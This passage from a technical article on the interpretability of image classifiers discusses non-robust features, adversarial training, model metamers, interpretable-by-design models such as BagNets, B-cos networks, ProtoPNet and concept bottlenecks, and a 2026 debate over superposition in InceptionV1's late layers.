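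A shortcut can be easy to read once someone finds it. For example, the network that distinguished doctors from nurses used gender. A shortcut makes a network hard to read only when people can't recognize the feature, or when they assume the network uses the same feature they would.

### Training against small changes

If non-robust features make networks hard to read, removing them should help. *Adversarial training* does this by attacking each training picture and teaching the network to label the altered version correctly:

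```
ordinary loss:      loss(x, y)
adversarial loss:   the largest loss(x + δ, y) over all changes δ no bigger than ε
```

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared the final features of ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50s. For each network, they adjusted one picture until its final features nearly matched those of a second, unrelated picture. The result still looked like the first picture when they used the ordinary network, but looked like the second when they used the adversarially trained one. In that network, pictures with similar features also looked similar to people.

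Adversarial training also improved feature visualization. Maximizing one final feature of the adversarially trained network produced patterns that people could easily recognize, even without any of the usual constraints. Different starting pictures led to the same kind of pattern, which also appeared in the photographs that activated the feature most. For the ordinary network, the results usually looked meaningless. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) found a similar difference in gradients, which lined up with visible edges and other features only after adversarial training.

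These results fit the claim that ordinary networks use patterns people can't see, but they also fit Gorton and Lewis's account, in which adversarial training reduces the overlap between features. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy, by about 13 percentage points for Wong and colleagues' ResNet-50 on ImageNet. As with sparse layers, what people learn from the network that is easier to read may not apply to the ordinary one.

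### Pictures that only one network recognizes

Adversarial examples are pictures that look the same to people but that a network classifies differently. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied the reverse in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A *model metamer* is a synthesized picture that produces nearly the same activations as a photograph at a chosen layer. Later layers then match too, so the network gives both pictures the same label. They made metamers much as Mahendran and Vedaldi rebuilt pictures from a layer, but without penalizing unnatural pixels.

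People sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They could usually recognize metamers from early layers, which resembled the original photographs. They recognized fewer from deeper layers, and their accuracy was close to chance for the last layers of standard networks, where many of the metamers looked like noise.

Networks trained without labels gave much the same result. Training on the repainted version of ImageNet didn't make the metamers easier to recognize either, so the preference for texture can't be the cause. Adversarial training did make them easier to recognize, while training with random changes of the same size did not. But people still recognized late-layer metamers from adversarially trained networks less well than natural pictures. Among these networks, those that resisted attacks better didn't have significantly more recognizable metamers, so something besides resistance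 to attack seems to matter.

Like people, other networks usually failed to recognize a standard network's late-layer metamers, and the metamers that people found hardest to recognize tended to be hard for other networks too. Much of the mismatch is therefore specific to each network. This is consistent with Ilyas and colleagues' finding that networks share non-robust features. Metamers show which differences between pictures a network ignores, and two networks can use many of the same features while ignoring different things.

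Metamers may seem to be stronger evidence than they are about whether people can understand a classifier. A wheel detector might work predictably on every photograph and still respond to a pattern of noise that never occurs in photographs. Someone could describe that detector well enough for ordinary use, but the description would fail on pictures built to exploit the detector.

### How much of the illegibility this explains

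The relabeling experiment shows that patterns people don't notice are enough to train a fairly accurate classifier, but not how much an ordinary classifier relies on them when it can also use features like ears and wheels. The 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 doesn't measure how much of the original 95.3% came from these patterns, because the same pictures may be classifiable by either kind of feature.

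The accuracy of adversarially trained networks gives a rough idea of how much a classifier needs features that small changes to an image can reverse. On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept more than four fifths of the ordinary network's accuracy, and some of the loss may come from the harder training task rather than the missing features. Most of the accuracy therefore seems possible without these features, although an ordinary network may still use them heavily because nothing in its training discourages it.

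People can understand features that they don't use themselves. With a description and a ruler, someone can predict when a filter will respond to stripes three pixels wide, even if they can't see the stripes in a photograph. People have also learned to recognize InceptionV1's fine-to-smooth detectors. Ilyas and colleagues' argument is strongest against explanations that use only everyday concepts such as ears and fur. Their experiments neither provide nor rule out a more technical description.

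This view best explains the noise in unconstrained visualizations and why people have trouble naming some late features. It probably accounts for part of the difficulty with InceptionV1's late layers, but no experiment here measures how much. It explains much less about the channel that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, since people can recognize both.

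## The view that a readable classifier must be designed

Some researchers start with a classifier trained only for accuracy, then read its neurons one by one, separate mixtures or look for features that people don't use. Others think that such classifiers, including InceptionV1, are hard to read because nobody built them to be readable, and that the solution is to build ones that are.

Rudin (2018) makes this case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A black box here is a model that is too complicated for people to understand, or one that its owner keeps secret. An explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the explanation computed exactly what the black box computes, we could use it instead, so an explanation that still needs the original must be wrong somewhere. For example, an explanation that matches the black box in 90% of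 cases misrepresents it in the rest.

An explanation can match a model's outputs without describing how the model produced them. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could match most of the predictions even though the model never uses race.

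Rudin makes a different complaint, that heatmaps leave out too much. In one example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on the same picture of a dog.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that accurate models must be hard to read. The best evidence for this view comes from tables whose columns already have a clear meaning. On records from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offenses predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors.

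A more general argument is that a limited amount of data usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. If this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes some simple ones. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version of this ban that puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box, and predicts that this version would rule out nearly all black boxes for such decisions.

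Readable models are harder to build for pictures because a pixel has no meaning on its own. A short list of rules about pixels would be useless, so a readable model first has to learn features that people can understand. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that readability is much harder to define there. The general argument gives reason to think a readable model exists, but no method for finding one. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) note that classifiers built on named attributes date back to at least 2009, and that ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy.

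The argument about faithfulness applies to models that imitate a network, but not to descriptions of the network's own parts. A class activation map, for example, splits InceptionV1's logit exactly, so it is incomplete but not wrong. If someone described all of InceptionV1 faithfully and understandably, Rudin would have to count the network as readable. Only evidence about neurons and features can show whether that is possible.

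Researchers have tried several ways to make image classifiers readable by design. Depending on the method, a person reads patches, pixels, examples or named concepts.

### BagNets add up evidence from small patches

By the last modules of InceptionV1, every position in the grid can depend on every pixel, so a heatmap gives only a rough location. Brendel and Bethge (2019) removed this uncertainty in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* by replacing many of the 3×3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1×1 filters, which don't widen the receptive field. In the resulting BagNets, each final position depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide.

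The network computes 2,048 features for each patch, and a linear layer turns them into a score for every class. Each class's logit is the average of its scores across all patches. This is the same sum as in a class activation map, but each term belongs to a known patch. Because the scores are averaged, the layout of the patches doesn't matter. Brendel and Bethge point out that for such a model, five unconnected wheels are better evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a whole bicycle.

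The patches with the highest scores show that the network relies on some odd cues. It often recognizes a tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the training pictures hold up their catch. It recognizes book jackets by their text, so it confuses them with T-shirts with writing on them.

The main objection is that a patch score doesn't show what in the patch mattered. A 33×33 patch contains 3,267 numbers, which pass through many layers to produce the score. The fingers, the green background or the edge between them could be responsible. Brendel and Bethge claim only that people can read how the network combines patches, not which features it uses inside each one. Small patches narrow the possibilities, and comparing many high-scoring patches narrows them further, but people still have to guess, as they do with photographs that activate a channel.

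BagNets may also help explain how ordinary networks work. The logits of the 33-pixel version correlate with those of VGG-16 at 0.88. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures in a way that kept their local textures, VGG-16's top-five accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Distant parts of a picture interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks, so BagNets are a poorer guide to those networks.

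### B-cos networks turn each picture's score into pixel weights

We could try to go from patches to single pixels. For any one picture, an ordinary ReLU network already reduces to a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant, but the weights usually look like noise. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed the basic unit so that training would make these weights look like the things the network detects. In the formulas below, |x| is the length of the input list, and the cosine is 1 when weights and input point in the same direction:

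```
ordinary unit:  |w| · |x| · cos(w, x)
B-cos unit:     |x| · |cos(w, x)|^B · (sign of the cosine)
```

Suppose the input has length 10, the weights have length 1, and B is 2. If the cosine between them is 0.9, the ordinary unit outputs 9 and the B-cos unit 8.1. If the cosine is 0.3, they output 3 and 0.9. The B-cos unit therefore responds much less to inputs that match its weights poorly. Its output can't exceed the input's length, and reaches it only when the input and weights point in the same direction. Training rewards large outputs for the correct class, which pushes the weights toward patterns that occur in pictures of that class.

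Böhle and colleagues also removed ReLU, max pooling and batch normalization. Each layer then multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input, so for any picture all the layers combine into one list of pixel weights per class. Multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding the results gives the network's output for that class, apart from a fixed bias.

To test these summaries, they arranged nine pictures from different classes in a 3×3 grid and measured how much of the evidence for each class fell on the picture of that class. The B-cos summaries scored close to the maximum. No method they tried on ordinary networks, including Grad-CAM, scored as well.

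A faithful summary still needs interpreting. The weights change with every picture, so we can't predict how the network will treat one husky from an exact summary for another. The summary shows which pixels counted and in what colors, but a person has to decide whether they form an ear or a patch of fur. Weights that line up with a picture also tend to look like it, so some of the visual appeal is built in, and the grid test is better evidence than the resemblance.

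Böhle and colleagues can reply that the same method works for every neuron inside the network, so people can look for patterns across pictures. They examined 100 pictures by hand for each of several neurons and found that each neuron's summaries reliably highlighted one thing, such as wheels or eyes. Some other neurons responded to watermarks, which a classifier should not use. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) extends the design to transformers.

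### Prototype networks compare parts with examples

People often explain what they see by comparison, such as by saying that a bird's head looks like a certain sparrow's. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes ProtoPNet, a network built to make this kind of comparison. Rudin uses ProtoPNet as an example of a readable image classifier.

ProtoPNet starts with the convolutional layers of an ordinary network, which produce a 7×7 grid with a list of numbers at each position. It also stores a set of prototypes, which are lists of the same length. For each prototype, the network finds the closest position in the grid and turns the squared distance *d²* into a similarity:

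```
similarity = ln( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )
```

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. Each class's logit is a weighted sum of the similarities.

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes per species. Extra terms in the loss pull parts of each picture toward a prototype of the right species and away from those of other species. At intervals, training replaces every prototype with the nearest list of numbers computed from part of a training picture of its species, so people can see which part of a photograph each prototype came from. In one example, the network recognized a red-bellied woodpecker partly because its head had a similarity of 6.5 to a stored woodpecker head and its wing a similarity of 4.4 to a stored wing.

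This explanation is part of the calculation, but it assumes that lists close together in the network come from parts that look alike to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that this assumption can fail in both directions. They first changed pixel values by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. ProtoPNet still classified the species correctly, but it now matched the stored head to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had previously given the real head.

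In their second experiment, which needed no attacker, they saved the training pictures of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files and left the rest unchanged. When they gave the trained network clean test pictures of those species, the similarities dropped sharply, although the clean and compressed versions look almost the same to people. The network had learned to use the compression marks, but its explanation still pointed to heads and wings.

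Hoffmann and colleagues, who don't reject prototypes altogether, found that adversarial training and altered training pictures made the comparisons more reliable but reduced accuracy somewhat. These changes may fix the two failures, but a matching pair of pictures still doesn't show whether color, shape or something else made them similar.

### Concept bottlenecks predict names first

This question doesn't arise in a *concept bottleneck model*, because people name its concepts in advance. Koh and colleagues replaced a layer near the end of an ordinary network with one that has a neuron for each concept, and trained each neuron to predict whether its concept is present. The final layer receives only these predictions. For CUB, they used 112 concepts, such as wing color and beak shape.

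The following made-up example has four concepts and two species of cuckoo. The picture shows a yellow-billed cuckoo, but a shadow makes its bill look dark.

| Concept | Score | Weight for yellow-billed | Weight for black-billed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow bill | 0.1 | 3 | −3 |
| Reddish wings | 0.3 | 2 | −2 |
| Red ring around the eye | 0.6 | −2 | 2 |
| White belly | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The logit for "yellow-billed" is 0.3 + 0.6 − 1.2 + 0.9 = 0.6, and the logit for "black-billed" is −0.3 − 0.6 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 1.2, so the model assigns "black-billed" a probability of 65%. A birdwatcher can see that the bill is yellow without knowing the species, and changes the first score to 1. The logits become 3.3 and −1.5, and the model assigns "yellow-billed" a probability of 99%.

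Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by filling in the recorded concept values. On knee X-rays, where the model grades arthritis from 0 to 3, correcting two of ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with birds, though a large improvement required several.

How well corrections work depends on how the model was trained. The final layer can learn from true concept values or from the network's own scores, or the whole model can learn concepts and labels together. Training them together gave the most accurate bird classifier. But in an X-ray model whose training put too much emphasis on the final grade, the scores no longer represented the concepts they were named after, and replacing them with true values slightly increased the error.

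### What concept scores can hide

A score between 0 and 1 can carry more information than a yes or no. If "yellow bill" scores 0.12 for one species and 0.14 for another, a person will read both as "no", but the final layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this *leakage*.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated it with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their model classified digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the pictures, so both concepts were always false and the model should have been right about half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

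The concept scores were trained before the odd-or-even task, so they hadn't adapted to it. But a digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a slightly higher score than one that doesn't, and these small differences carry a lot of information about which digit it is.

One possible fix is to round every score to 0 or 1. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy back to near chance on artificial tasks where the concepts gave no information about the label. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that, after rounding, even a modest number of meaningless concepts can carry more information about the pictures than we might expect.

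Leakage also affects CUB, the standard test for these models. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. A network that recognizes the species can therefore predict all the concepts correctly without detecting each one in the picture. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that these labels agree with what annotators saw in individual pictures only about 82% of the time. When they trained classifiers on the annotators' answers, the best one identified 37.5% of birds. Published concept models identify over 70%, so something other than the recorded concepts must be helping them.

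Saralajew and colleagues tested what extra information the concept scores carried by predicting the concepts from BagNet patches instead of whole pictures. A linear layer's accuracy when using the concept scores fell from 72% with a ResNet-50 to 43% with 33-pixel patches. Much of the extra information therefore came from outside the area where a person would check for a concept.

Even the scores from small patches often peaked in the wrong place. The strongest response was near the right spot for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the network was using the head to predict the color of the belly, wings and tail. Training on labels for individual pictures narrowed the gap to 59% and 46%. A birdwatcher who corrects a belly color in a model trained without those labels is changing what the final layer uses as evidence about the head.

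If the list of concepts is incomplete, a model has to get the missing information from somewhere else, and Saralajew and colleagues agree that not all leakage is a defect. The annotations are also noisy, so 37.5% isn't a strict limit on what a model that uses only the concepts could achieve. But we can't credit a model's accuracy to its concepts until someone has checked where that accuracy comes from.

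### Letting other models choose the concepts

Labeling 112 concepts for thousands of birds is expensive, and nobody has done it for all of ImageNet. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) credits models like CLIP with removing this obstacle. A language model lists concepts for each class, and CLIP or a similar model scores how well each concept fits a picture. A concept layer then learns to predict those scores.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports a serious flaw in several popular versions of these models. When the researchers replaced the concepts with random strings of letters or, in another test, with terms from Roman law, the models still classified more than 85% of pictures correctly on a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

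The reason is that both the concept layer and the final layer were linear:

```
concept scores = C · f
logits         = W · (C · f) = (W · C) · f
```

Two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to one weighted sum of the final features *f*. If there are enough different concepts, training can set *W* to cancel the effect of *C*, whatever the concepts are called. The random set had 2,500 strings, more than the 2,048 final features of the ResNet-50 in the test.

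Putting a ReLU inside the concept layer prevents this. Accuracy with random strings then dropped by roughly 25 percentage points, so the choice of concepts made a difference. This doesn't show that each score tracks its concept, and Tapli and colleagues say their improved models still need testing for leakage.

### How much accuracy the designs cost

The table compares each design with an ordinary network from the same study. In the last two rows, the ordinary classifier is a linear layer on the same image encoder, the network that turns a picture into features.

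| Design | Task | Readable design | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | ImageNet, top five guesses | 87.6% | 90.1% (VGG-16) |
| B-cos Inception v3 | ImageNet | 75.4% | 77.3% |
| B-cos DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| ProtoPNet with ResNet-34 | Birds, cropped pictures | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ProtoPNet with VGG-19 | Birds, cropped pictures | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| Concept bottleneck, trained jointly | Birds | 80.1% | 82.5% |
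| Concept bottleneck with ResNet-50 (2026) | 100 ImageNet classes | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| Concept bottleneck with Perception Encoder (2026) | 100 ImageNet classes | 96.1% | 96.6% |

Most of the accuracy losses are between half a point and three points, and one prototype network beat its ordinary counterpart. VGG-16 is a lenient comparison for BagNets, since the ordinary ResNet-50 in the texture experiments reached 92.9%. BagNets are also slower, processing about 155 pictures per second compared with 570 for a ResNet-50, and B-cos networks can take up to 60% longer than ordinary ones.

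*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan et al., 2026) lists published accuracies for concept bottlenecks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The highest are 74.0% with convolutional encoders and 83.7% with vision transformers. The paper's own model classifies images using only captions written by another AI model, and its accuracy is 73.9%. A person can read everything this classifier receives, but can't see how the other model produced the captions.

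These figures support Rudin's claim that some kinds of readability reduce accuracy on pictures only slightly. They don't show how much accuracy a classifier would lose if people could read it from start to finish, because ProtoPNet and concept bottlenecks still rely on ordinary layers to produce their similarities and scores. The best 2026 result relies mostly on the Perception Encoder, which is as hard to read as any other large network. When Saralajew and colleagues also required concept scores to come from small patches, accuracy fell by 29 points, and many of the scores still came from the wrong part of the bird.

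## Were InceptionV1's late layers packed or badly trained?

Concept bottlenecks and prototype networks still depend on ordinary layers that people can't read. If people could learn to read those layers, these designs would matter less. The late layers of InceptionV1 are the best-known example of layers that researchers tried to read and mostly couldn't. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network packs unrelated features into shared neurons.

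In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish that explanation for InceptionV1, withdrew it. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* blames the confusion on a design that made the late layers learn badly and on weak tools for studying neurons. Cammarata, who now works at the AI company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

The answer affects where to start when studying the network. If the late layers are packed, researchers first have to separate the features mixed together in the neurons, usually with a sparse autoencoder. If the layers were only badly trained, researchers can improve the design and study the neurons directly.

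### The evidence for packing

The most famous example is neuron 55 in module 4e, or 4e:55. Olah and colleagues described it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They concluded that these shared no visual feature, because feature visualization produced whiskers and eyes in some pictures and shiny car fronts in others.

Olah and colleagues also described a circuit that seemed to show packing as it happened. A channel in module 4c detects cars and passes its signal to several channels in the next module that mostly respond to dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog channels. Later layers could recover it as long as cars and dogs rarely appeared in the same place.

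A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose four channels each detect a dog from a different angle. A dog raises one of them to 1, while a car raises all four to 0.5. A later neuron could then read the car from the combination:

```
car                = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)
dog from one angle = (1, 0, 0, 0)
reader             = max(0, 0.5·d1 + 0.5·d2 + 0.5·d3 + 0.5·d4 − 0.5)
```

The reader outputs 0.5 for the car and 0 for the dog, so the four channels store five features. But two dogs at different angles would also give 0.5, the same output as a car.

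The last layer before the class scores seemed even more confusing, and Cammarata recalls that almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. The layer has 1,024 channels, enough to give each of the network's 1,000 classes its own, so the number of classes gives no clear reason for packing. But the network may still need more channels than it has, since it could use thousands of features, such as kinds of fur, wheels and backgrounds, to tell the classes apart.

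### A V shape instead of a cat and a car

Cammarata now thinks 4e:55 detects a V shape. Gao Yunyi's *推翻一切！* (2026), an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes how Cammarata's team reached this conclusion. Ordinary feature visualization maximizes a neuron's activation, and it can do this by adding details that have little to do with the neuron's function. ImageNet has so many pictures of cats and dogs that these details are often whiskers and fur.

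The team adjusted the constraints on the search to keep it close to how real photographs activate the network. They also looked for pictures that inhibit the neuron. Pointed fox faces, flames, the pointed fronts of cars and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats excited it, while round faces, balls and wheels inhibited it.

The pictures that inhibit the neuron are evidence about its incoming weights, but ReLU makes the neuron output zero for a wheel, just as it does for anything else that fails to excite the neuron, so later layers don't receive this information. The new constraints also need checking, because a search that favors natural-looking patterns could hide part of what the neuron detects.

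A broad description such as "V shape" is easy to find after the fact. Suppose someone considers 200 simple properties, such as pointed, shiny or symmetrical, and each applies to a random tenth of all objects. The chance that at least one property applies to both of two unrelated objects is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. For three objects the chance is 18%, and for five it is 0.2%.

So the fact that a cat's face and a car's front both resemble a V is weak evidence. The foxes, flames and water jets are better evidence if the team predicted them from the description, but much weaker if the team used them to come up with it.

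Some pictures would separate the two readings more cleanly:

| Test picture | If the neuron detects a V | If it mixes cats and cars |
|---|---|---|
| A plain V on a white background | Strong response | Weak response |
| A flame | Strong response | Weak response |
| A round-faced cat | Weak response | Strong response |
| A flat-fronted van | Weak response | Strong response |

Cammarata and colleagues used drawings in much the same way in 2020 to test InceptionV1's curve detectors. Carter and colleagues described an earlier example of an odd pair, baseballs and sharks, that the network turned out to represent similarly.

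Another test is to examine the incoming weights of neuron 4e:55. In the usual numbering, the first 256 channels of module 4e belong to its 1×1 branch, so this neuron takes a weighted sum of module 4d's 528 channels at a single position. It can't build a V by joining strokes at different positions, the way the arch detector described earlier joins its lines.

If the neuron detects V shapes in general, its largest positive weights should come from channels that respond to pointed outlines on many kinds of objects. If it is a mixture, some of those weights should come from cat channels and others from car channels. It could also be partly both, if training put cats and cars on the same neuron because both have a V-shaped outline and then added details specific to each.

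### The hidden car

Storing a car across several dog channels is useful only if something later recovers it, as the reader does in the four-channel example. Cammarata reports that nothing in InceptionV1 reads that combination. This argument about the car-and-dog circuit doesn't depend on finding the right word for a neuron.

According to Gao, the team used AI agents to trace gradients through the circuit and measure the effect of cutting connections. They concluded that the "dog" channels detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Dogs dominated the synthesized pictures because the training set contains far more dogs than cars. The car signal passes through these channels to later circuits for both cars and dogs.

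Later layers therefore use these channels. A car circuit can use "facing the camera" as one clue among several, without decoding a hidden car from the pattern across all the channels. This explanation is simpler than superposition and accounts for the connections that surprised researchers in 2019, when Olah and Cammarata found the circuit.

However, it is difficult to rule out that any later neurons use the pattern. A single neuron with weights like those in the example would be easy to spot, but many neurons could each use a small part of the pattern. To test for this, researchers could remove only the car's contribution to the dog channels and check whether the network gets worse at recognizing cars in ways that losing the "facing the camera" clue wouldn't explain.

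Olah and colleagues published only one circuit of this kind. Cammarata never saw another and doesn't know of anyone who has published a second. If the new reading is right, the most direct evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 is gone. The toy models still show that small networks can pack features, but they can't show that InceptionV1 did.

### Growth by small steps

Cammarata proposes *recursive generalization* in place of superposition. A neuron begins by detecting one thing and gradually extends to related things, and then to things related to those. For example, a neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

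Gao gives the example of a neuron that detects yellow rapeseed flowers. It might come to respond to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli might think the network had grouped them at random.

Superposition and recursive generalization predict different groupings. Suppose a layer has two neurons for four features:

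| | Grouped by similarity | Grouped to avoid confusion |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | Sedan or van | Sedan or Siamese cat |
| Second neuron | Siamese or Persian cat | Van or Persian cat |

With the first grouping, the network can tell cars from cats but can no longer tell a sedan from a van. With the second, a later layer could use a road or a sofa in the background to work out which animal or vehicle is present, so all four features remain distinguishable. Recursive generalization leads to the first grouping, while superposition favors the second because sedans and Siamese cats rarely appear together.

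To see which kind of grouping occurs in InceptionV1, Cammarata retrained the original design and followed its least legible neurons. The retrained model's late layers were still messy, but the neurons seemed to expand to respond to sensibly related features. This is the most relevant evidence about the old design because it doesn't rely on a modern replacement.

This explanation also has a weakness, since a chain of small steps can connect almost any two things. If a neuron responds to flowers early in training, to yellow balls later and to broccoli last, the chain describes what happened. If it starts responding to flowers and broccoli at the same time, the chain is only a story invented afterwards. A fair test would check whether the pictures a neuron starts responding to are closer to what it already detected than randomly chosen pictures are.

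Even if recursive generalization explains how a neuron came to respond to both flowers and broccoli, the neuron is still hard to use in an explanation. A positive weight from it to a later neuron could be evidence for flowers or for broccoli. Knowing how the mixture arose helps most when it leads to a description that covers everything the neuron responds to.

### The retrained network

Cammarata also trained a version of InceptionV1 with the same size and training pictures, but with changes that designers have since introduced to help deep layers learn. Cammarata describes 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer as easily interpretable and the whole network as broadly legible. Gao puts the earlier estimate for the original InceptionV1's last layer at about 5%, and names ConvNeXt as one of the modern designs with readable last layers.

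If the comparison holds up, it shows that a network of this size can learn ImageNet without an unreadable last layer, so neither the task nor the number of neurons makes such a layer inevitable. It doesn't show why the original layer was unreadable, because the change that made the new layer readable may have had several effects, and the comparison doesn't identify which one mattered.

Superposition depends on more than the number of neurons, so changing the design could also reduce it. A better design might make a packed layer readable by lining up features with single neurons, or by letting the network do the same job with fewer features.

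Fading gradients, which InceptionV1's designers worried about, do the most harm to the early layers because those are furthest from the loss. But InceptionV1's early layers are the readable ones, so the simplest version of the "badly trained" explanation also has a problem.

Cammarata instead thinks that problems with the design made the later layers "overflow". The lack of residual connections may be one cause. Information can't skip a layer in InceptionV1, so each module has to pass on everything that later modules need as well as compute something new. But a layer that overflows for this reason has too few neurons, which is the same problem superposition is supposed to solve. The disagreement is then about whether the network responds to the shortage by grouping related things or unrelated ones.

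Dropout, which switched off random final features during training, is another possible cause. Spreading the evidence for each class over several channels protects against losing any one of them, but with only 1,024 channels for 1,000 classes, the classes would have to share channels. Researchers could test these causes by changing one part of the design at a time and measuring how many neurons become readable.

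The figure of 99% to 100% also depends on what counts as easily interpretable. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations) have one main function. Cammarata notes that this share changes with how many weak activations people include and what they count as one thing, and warns against treating a single cleanliness score as precise.

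Other researchers' results are hard to reconcile with such a high figure. Godfrey and colleagues found that the neurons of a ConvNeXt matched far fewer named concepts than those of a ResNet-50. In a 2026 test of 100 neurons from a convolutional version of DINOv3, an AI rater found a clear shared concept in only 28.

These tests may have missed readable neurons. Godfrey and colleagues used a fixed list of concepts, which might not include "V shape" or "facing the camera". The DINOv3 neurons came from a middle layer of a network trained without labels, and the rater saw synthesized pictures. Still, the differences are large enough to justify testing the retrained network with the same methods. People could also try to predict its neurons' activations on new photographs using only written descriptions of the neurons. That would be a closer test of legibility than asking whether a neuron's top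 pictures make sense.

### Larger and smaller networks

Cammarata trained versions of the improved network over a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for different kinds. The number of weights grows with the square of the width, so if "size" means the number of weights and all the layers widen together, a 300-fold range corresponds to about 17 times as many neurons per layer.

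Gao describes a more extreme test on module 3b. Cammarata cut its 480 channels to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Because InceptionV1 has no residual connections, no information could bypass the narrow layer. All ten remaining neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and loops, replacing the ten curve detectors for different orientations, and two others responded to various round shapes.

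This result fits recursive generalization better than a simple version of superposition, in which a shortage of neurons should produce ten confusing mixtures. But the toy models of superposition don't always predict mixtures, because they pack features together only when those features are rare.

Module 3b is one of the less likely places to find packing, because curves, edges and textures are common. The original curve channel 379, for instance, was active in 11% of cases, and a neuron that combines ten orientations would be active more often. Module 4e or 5b would be a better place for the same test, because features such as car fronts and cat faces are much rarer.

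Toy models can also merge features that tend to occur together, keeping what the features share and losing their differences. Curves at neighboring orientations often activate together, so a "curves and loops" neuron isn't surprising whether the layers were packed or badly trained. A neuron that combined curves with, say, green patches would have been much stronger evidence for packing.

The narrow network's ten channels on a 28×28 grid hold 7,840 numbers, compared with 376,320 in the original module. If its accuracy fell sharply, the network probably discarded most of its features, as the toy models do when packing causes too much interference. If accuracy stayed high, the ten neurons must carry more information than their short descriptions suggest.

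Researchers can look for that extra information with a linear probe. Suppose a small network has one neuron for all cars. If no weighted sum of the layer's neurons can separate sedans from vans, the network has merged them. Otherwise, the layer still represents the difference in a combination of neurons, even though each neuron has a simple name.

Comparing networks of different sizes could also help settle what counts as a feature. By Elhage and colleagues' working definition, sedans and vans are separate features if larger networks consistently have separate neurons for them. The small network's car neuron would then represent both. People may be happy to call it a car neuron, but they can't use that label to predict how strongly it will respond to a van.

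### What the autoencoders found

Researchers using sparse autoencoders have found structure in InceptionV1 that people missed when they studied its neurons one by one. The additional curve detectors Gorton found, which combine several neurons, are in the early layers, where nobody blames bad training. This evidence holds even if Cammarata is right about 4e:55 and the hidden car.

A combination of neurons can be meaningful without superposition. For example, if one neuron detects curves at 0 degrees and another detects curves at 30 degrees, a curve at 15 degrees will activate both moderately, so their sum works as a detector for that orientation. Someone who studies the neurons separately will miss this detector, but the network hasn't packed unrelated features into them.

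Recursive generalization explains some of the neurons Gorton studied more easily than others. Neuron 376 in module 3b responds to boundaries, especially furry ones, and could easily be a general detector that developed a more specialized response. Neuron 359 is harder to explain because it responds to curves at two very different orientations. Some shared feature or a path of intermediate curves would need to connect the two, and training checkpoints could show whether the neuron ever followed such a path.

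*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended this work to the later modules, 4a to 4e. Similar features often gathered in the same branch of a module, such as the 5×5 branch or one of the 1×1 branches, and the pattern seemed consistent across modules. This suggests that the late layers have some order. But the branches use filters of different sizes, so certain features would gather in certain branches whether or not the neurons within each branch are packed.

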